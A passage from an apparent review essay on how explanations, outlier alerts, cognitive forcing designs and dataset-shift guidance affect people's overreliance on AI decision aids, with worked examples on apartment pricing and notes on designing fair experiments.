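Some explanations of real predictions come closer to the factors. In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw photographs of similar meals than when they saw lists of ingredients. For example, when the AI mistook churros for fries, people could compare the churros with photographs of real fries. In the chest X-ray study by Han and colleagues, the card led readers to look at the image again and may have made them less likely to adopt wrong advice without checking.

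These successes rule out the claim that explanations always increase overreliance. They depend on people being able to check the answer against the material in front of them. Anyone can compare two photographs of food, and a doctor can look again for fluid on an X-ray, but no explanation, however good, lets someone check from a defendant's record whether that person will reoffend. This difference may be why Zhang and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones.

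In most of the prediction tasks that Liu and colleagues list in their review of earlier work, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In the one notable exception they describe, people with an AI did better than the AI alone at judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions. People alone were nearly as accurate as the AI on those tasks, and they could find or work out the answer from the text. People could also read the biographies, but the model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than they were on the longer ones, so overruling it was usually a mistake.

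Some favourable results come from tests that were very unlikely to produce unfavourable ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* states its main finding in its title, but this pilot study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept all advice would therefore have done well. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired participants' performance.

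### Why people still miss a mistake they could see

An explanation can help people notice an AI's mistake only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. The photographs looked different because the fries didn't match the churros. The apartment formula showed the same $350,000 per bathroom for every apartment, including those the model priced well, so it looked no different when the model was wrong. A fluent paragraph about a skin condition may also read much the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

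To correct an AI, people also need knowledge that it lacks or has failed to use. Doctors judging skin lesions had such knowledge, while laypeople mostly didn't. In the defendant tasks, people predicted correctly about 55% of the time on the out-of-distribution cases, so they had little knowledge they could use to correct the model, even though it was doing badly.

The studies of clinicians and nurses show that these two conditions aren't always enough. In both, the explanations gave participants grounds for doubt and participants had the relevant knowledge, but they didn't use it once they saw a prediction.

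People may need a prompt about the case itself before they use what they know. The X-ray card and the alert about an apartment's layout are prompts of this kind, and neither describes how the model works.

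## Designing and testing decision aids for atypical cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three ways to present a model. The aid could warn people about outliers, ask for their own prediction before showing the model's, or hide the model's internals until someone asks to see them. Their Experiments 3 and 4 give some support to the first two, and the researchers leave further tests to future work. Designers can also build a model with fewer features, or state which kinds of cases it doesn't cover.

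### Outlier alerts

The price model returns a price for any input, so an outlier alert needs a second model that scores how unusual a case is. The second model has to check combinations of features. Suppose 1,000 past sales include 500 one-bedroom apartments and 100 apartments with three bathrooms. Neither feature is rare on its own, and if they were unrelated, about 50 apartments would have both. If only one apartment has both, a model that checks each feature separately will miss it.

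The score measures how rare a case is, so it can flag an apartment that the model prices well. It would also miss Meehl's professor with the broken leg, because the model has no input for the injury.

If atypical cases are rare, most alerts will be false alarms, even with a fairly good detector. For example, if 20 of 1,000 cases are atypical, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will raise 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones.

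| | Atypical | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of the alerts flag cases that are actually atypical. If the model is badly wrong on half of the atypical cases, only about 7% of the alerts point to a serious error. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 16 of the 980 ordinary cases, or 1.6%. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more atypical cases.

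People who see many false alarms may stop reading alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. They may also act on the false ones. Suppose each of the 16 correct alerts brings a person's prediction $100,000 closer to the truth, a total gain of $1.6 million. The 98 false alerts would cancel that gain if they made predictions about $16,300 worse on average. Experiment 4 couldn't detect this harm, because the researchers chose which two apartments to flag and nobody saw a false alert.

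False alarms can lead a hospital to stop using a whole system. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Covid-19 pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model then produced so many false alerts that the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

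The form of an alert can also affect whether clinicians act on it. *Interruptive Clinical Decision Support Prompts More Suicide Risk Assessments* reports a randomised trial by Walsh and colleagues of 596 clinical encounters with neurology patients. Clinicians decided to screen for suicide risk in 42% of encounters with a pop-up warning, but in only 4% with a warning that didn't interrupt them. The alerts concerned the patient's risk, not the model's reliability, and the trial recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group. It therefore shows that interruptions led to more decisions to screen, but not whether those decisions were right. A designer worried about alert fatigue could keep pop-ups for the most extreme scores.

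An alert that shows the mistake itself should work better than one that only calls the case unusual. In an exploratory study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI sometimes suggested a route that went through a wall. People relied on the wrong route less when the display highlighted the crossing in blue (15 people) than when the explanation stopped after it (16 people). Software that can detect a wall crossing could also reject the route without asking anyone, and no such rule exists for apartment prices. An alert about a price could still be more specific than the one in Experiment 4, for example by showing that the model adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and that its data contain no similar one-bedroom apartment.

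### Asking for the person's own estimate first

People who estimate a price before seeing the model have to look at the apartment itself, with no number to anchor on. Experiment 3 used this order, and showing the model's weights did no measurable harm on the unusual apartments, but other parts of the procedure had also changed.

Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function. It interrupts quick, automatic judgement at the moment of decision, as a checklist or diagnostic "time-out" does in a hospital. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

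In one forcing design, people decided before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary displays showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some people had no AI. The table gives the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

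| Meals | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals that the AI got wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled accuracy and cut the share of people who followed its mistake from 64% to 48%, but people without any AI still did much better.

The forcing designs made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so they must have lowered it on the other meals. The averages imply that people were right on about 72% of those meals with the ordinary displays and 67% with the forcing designs. If those figures are accurate, the break-even share from the earlier section on corrections is about one in five, and the AI in this experiment was wrong slightly more often than that. With an AI that was wrong on only 5% of meals, the same designs would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage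 points. The estimate is rough because it depends on small differences between rounded averages.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that giving one's own answer first works better than a 30-second wait.

People rated the system as more complex with the forcing designs (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also reported trusting the AI and wanting to use the system slightly less, but neither difference was significant. The researchers describe a trade-off in which people like the most effective designs least. They base this partly on the finding that people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but this would also happen if trusting people simply followed more of its advice.

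Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, gave the best complete answer for 11% of the meals the AI got wrong, up from 2% with the ordinary displays. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the gap between them depends on the measure.

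Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and make people perform worse.

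Making people work harder also has no value in itself. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations that left part of the work to the user. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the earlier finding that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer.

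Asking for an estimate first fails if the estimate isn't independent, as seems to have happened in the pilot for Experiment 3. A busy employee could also type in any number to see the model's answer. And people who form their own opinion first may stick to it too firmly, as the bread shop managers did when they didn't follow most of the algorithm's good recommendations.

### Showing the internals on request

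Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed hiding the model's weights behind a button, but didn't test this. People would first see only the apartment and the predicted price, so the weights wouldn't distract them. They could still open the formula if they wanted it.

The closest experiments don't isolate the effect of hiding an explanation. The button in the meal experiment hid the AI's suggestion together with its explanation, so the result can't show what hiding only the explanation would do. *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four types of explanation that people could request. CG3HCI's *Paper Accepted at IUI 2025* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own group, reports no significant differences among the four in accuracy or overreliance. This comparison doesn't show whether people do better when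 an explanation is always visible.

In that study, people who requested help were less confident. Cau and Spano suggest that asking for support may undermine confidence, but people who are already unsure may be more likely to ask.

The same difficulty affects any comparison between people who press a button and people who don't. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) examined whether people's usual ways of making decisions predict how they use AI. Its 810 participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers and explanations while they judged claims about food. If habits affect who presses the button, then for a fair test researchers need to randomly assign people to a button or a permanent display and compare everyone in each group, including those who never press the button.

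A button also doesn't help a person who has overlooked the third bathroom, since that person has no reason to press it. Someone who does press it may find the sum reassuring. A registered trial, *Value of AI Explanations*, could show why people want to see an explanation. Participants bid to see the main reason for an AI's prediction that a loan has a high risk of default. Some winners see it before they make their final prediction and others only afterwards, when it can no longer help them. If the second group bids as much as the first, they are probably paying to satisfy their curiosity.

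### Using fewer features

Shortening the formula from eight features to two made it easier for people to predict the visible model's output, but it did not keep them from being misled on the three-bathroom apartment. The shorter formula also left out the number of bedrooms, which a model needs to price apartments with unusual layouts.

People may also think a short formula is too simple. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants might have viewed the two-feature model differently if they had known that the other six features would not make it more accurate. They also mention a three-feature version that includes bedrooms, which might have seemed more sensible, but they tested neither idea.

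A short formula still suits some jobs. Field workers, for example, may need a rule they can apply without a computer. People may also be more willing to adopt a simple model, though the experiments didn't measure this. Adoption would matter because people with any version of the apartment model did much better on ordinary apartments than people without one.

### Stating where the model does not apply

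Some of the most useful warnings concern facts that no one could see in the case itself, such as that the pretrial model's data included no one under 25. The apartment model could carry a similar note that its data cover only Upper West Side sales between 2013 and 2015.

Medicine has detailed guidance on this problem, which it calls dataset shift. A model performs worse because the data it now receives differ from the data that developers used to build it. Finlayson and colleagues offer a checklist in three parts, covering changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives examples:

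- A system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several hospitals.
- A model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes scored 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- A model that predicted deaths in intensive care got suddenly worse when the hospital changed its record-keeping software.
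- A skin cancer detector's rate of correctly clearing harmless marks varied by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker.

A doctor might notice the ink, but few clinicians would connect a strange risk score with a recent software update. Under the guidance, clinicians therefore report changes in their patients or practice and predictions that clash with their own judgement. A governance committee tracks equipment, software and accuracy, and can retrain the model or switch it off. Before using a model in a new setting, the committee can also run it "silently", recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians, and compare them with what happens.

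The guidance draws on real failures but doesn't test whether written limits improve decisions. Clinicians could easily skip a long list of exclusions on a crowded screen. Asking them to report clashes with the aid also has a weakness, because the clinician may be wrong.

An aid could withhold its prediction when software can check that a case falls outside a limit, such as an age range. The apartment experiments offer some support for this, since people without a model priced the real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment more accurately than people who had seen the model's prediction. But an unreliable check would also withhold useful predictions. On ordinary apartments in Experiment 1, people without a model erred by $94,000 more on average than people with one. If the detector in the invented example withheld 114 predictions, the 98 false alarms would add about $9.2 million of error. The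 16 correct alarms would each have to reduce error by about $576,000 on average to offset this. Withholding therefore makes more sense for a clear boundary, such as an age that the data exclude, than for a statistical score.

### Keeping the internals visible to developers and auditors

The people who build and check a model can still see its weights when the person pricing apartments cannot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the weights to design odd apartments that exposed a weakness in their model, and they note that finding such a weakness in a black-box model would have taken much more work.

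Developers can do the same before release. For each large weight, they can think of a case in which its effect would be absurd and calculate the model's prediction for that case. If the prediction is bad, they can add a feature, such as the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, or write an alert. Developers have time to search the formula for these problems, while an ordinary user is trying to price an apartment.

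There is some experimental evidence that explanations help people improve a model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and then retrained the model. People who saw explanations of both the data and the model raised its accuracy more than people who saw only one of these. All three groups saw some explanation, so the comparison can't show how much explanations helped compared with having none.

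Auditors may also need to see the weights to check that a model is fair, for example that a bail model doesn't use a close substitute for race.

### Designing a fair test

A test of any of these options should give every group the same cases and predictions and change only the presentation, as the apartment experiments did. It also needs a group without a model. In the meal experiment, people without AI were right on 49% of the difficult meals. Without that comparison, the forcing designs would have seemed to nearly solve the problem. Comparing the accuracy of people who use the model with that of the model alone also shows whether the people add anything.

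Researchers should use a written rule to choose the atypical cases before they collect any answers. For example, they could draw from all recent sales whose combination of bedrooms and bathrooms accounts for less than 1% of the training data. If they pick cases the model gets badly wrong, people who distrust every odd prediction will look skilled. A rule based on rarity will include unusual apartments that the model prices well, and perhaps some that it prices too low. Real sales have known prices, so researchers can measure whether people's corrections make their estimates more accurate.

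One or two atypical cases are too few to estimate an average effect well, however many people take part. Suppose the effect of showing weights varies across atypical apartments with a standard deviation of $60,000. With k apartments, the estimated average effect has a standard error of at least $60,000/√k, which is $60,000 for one apartment and $15,000 for 16, even if thousands of people price each one.

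Each participant could price just two of the 16 atypical apartments, placed at random points among the ordinary ones, so that atypical cases would still be rare for that person. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave everyone the same apartments because varying them adds noise. Adding participants can compensate for that noise but not for having too few atypical cases.

Reports should then separate typical cases from atypical ones, and cases the model gets right from cases it gets wrong. In another study by Cau and Spano (2025), when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high one. A single average could hide both effects. The direction is unexpected, because people with a high need for cognition gained more on one measure in the meal experiment. Researchers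 should repeat the comparison before anyone designs different displays for different personalities.

### Calculating the most an explanation could add

Before running a test, researchers can work out whether an explanation could improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to do this with decision theory. Researchers first define the decision, the possible outcomes and a score for each combination of action and outcome. They then calculate the expected score of a perfect decision-maker, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the outcomes and always chooses the action with the best expected score.

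- R_∅ is this decision-maker's expected score without seeing any details of the case.
- R_X is the expected score after seeing all the features.
- R_H is the expected score after seeing only the decisions that real people made without the explanation.

The difference R_X − R_∅ is the most anyone could gain by using the features. The difference R_X − R_H is the part of that gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. An experiment measures how much people's actual score changes when they get the explanation.

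Suppose a price model is about right for 90 of 100 apartments and far too high for the other ten. People must accept or reject each price, and their score is the share of correct decisions. Accepting every price gives R_∅ = 0.90. If the features are enough to identify eight of the ten bad prices without any false alarms, R_X = 0.98, so using the features can raise the score by at most 0.08. If people without an explanation already reject six of the bad prices and accept everything else, R_H = 0.96. An explanation could then add at most two correct decisions per 100 apartments.

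Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help a perfect decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction. Software computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation adds no information about the outcome. Showing the apartment weights can therefore help only by making up for limits in how people use the facts on the screen.

The researchers applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Accuracy improved by about ten percentage points when the display highlighted the words that had influenced the AI and by eight when it showed similar reviews.

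But accuracy also rose by seven points when the display highlighted words at random. The 95% confidence intervals are 3 to 10 points for random highlighting and 7 to 13 for real highlighting, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content. Any highlighting may have made people read more closely or made them more willing to follow the AI. Finding the cause of an improvement requires a control such as random highlighting, because the calculation shows only how much room there is for improvement.

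In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what was already in people's own decisions, and none clearly improved accuracy. The researchers say that their method would have predicted this if it had been applied beforehand.

The method averages over all cases, so atypical ones have little effect on the score. If only 2% of apartments are odd, catching every mistake on them adds at most 0.02 to a score that measures the share of correct decisions. A score that gives more weight to serious mistakes would correct for this. The calculation also needs enough past cases to estimate how features relate to outcomes. With complex data such as X-rays, the researchers group similar cases to avoid overfitting, and a rare case could end up in a group of ordinary ones. People may also know things that the recorded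 features omit. Researchers can check this by testing whether adding people's decisions to the features improves the perfect decision-maker's score.

### Measuring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of decision aids and found three ways of measuring good reliance. Ten studies looked at whether people's final decisions followed the AI when it was right and departed from it when it was wrong. Another ten also considered what people had decided before they saw the advice. The remaining two examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

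These measures can give very different impressions of the same behaviour. In an invented example, the AI is wrong in all 100 yes-or-no cases. A person is right at first on 60 of them, then keeps the right answer on 45 and switches to the AI's wrong answer on 15. On the other 40, the person makes the same mistake as the AI from the start. A measure based only on final decisions gives an overreliance rate of 55%, while a measure of how often the person kept a correct first answer gives a resistance rate of 75% (45 of 60).

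The second measure better separates the AI's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway. But it requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. That step is also one of the forcing designs from the meal experiment, so measuring reliance this way may reduce the overreliance researchers want to measure. An aid that looks safe in such a study could do more harm in an office where people see the model's price immediately. Researchers could avoid the problem by collecting unaided answers from a separate group.

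The review also found that 20 of the studies tested people without relevant expertise and that seven used simulated AI. Many studies asked people how much they trusted the AI, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't show whether people rely on it appropriately.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Testing many displays on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI models instead of people. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations by effectiveness in the same order as people had, using a correlation that is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. The correlation averaged 0.65 across all models and studies, and every model's average was positive.

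The study on reliance is the most relevant to decision aids. Its main comparison covered three conditions, and the average correlation was 0.67. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with three conditions and no ties, a random order has a 50% chance of scoring 0.5 or more. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine scored 0.5. In a second reliance task, involving text, the AI models were already so accurate without help that explanations could make little difference.

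Kenny and colleagues explain that an AI model can be wrong about how well people do with each of two displays and still rank the displays correctly, as long as its errors are similar for both. Let e_1 and e_2 be the model's errors for the two displays, and d the true difference between people's average results. The ranking is correct if |e_1 − e_2| < |d|. Small differences between displays are therefore the hardest to reproduce, and the effects of visible weights in the apartment experiments were small compared with the variation between people.

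The errors may also differ between the two most relevant displays. An AI model can read eight weights and one bedroom count without tiring, so it may not overlook the count as a person might. If it does well with both displays, testing with it will not reveal the harm that visible weights do to people. No one has shown whether this happens with the apartment task.

Developers can use simulated people to train decision aids as well as to test them. But in the trial by Shu and colleagues, people were more accurate with explanations trained on volunteers' decisions than with explanations trained on a language model's imitation of people.

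Repeating a simulation makes its result more stable but doesn't bring it closer to how people behave. In tests by Kenny and colleagues, 100 runs recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings from a model's full set of runs. This measures the model's agreement with itself, so a model that is consistently wrong about people would also score well. The researchers recommend using AI models to narrow down a list of candidate explanations, then piloting the best ones with people. For atypical cases, the shortlist should be checked carefully, because an explanation that helps on average could rank above one that helps people catch rare mistakes.
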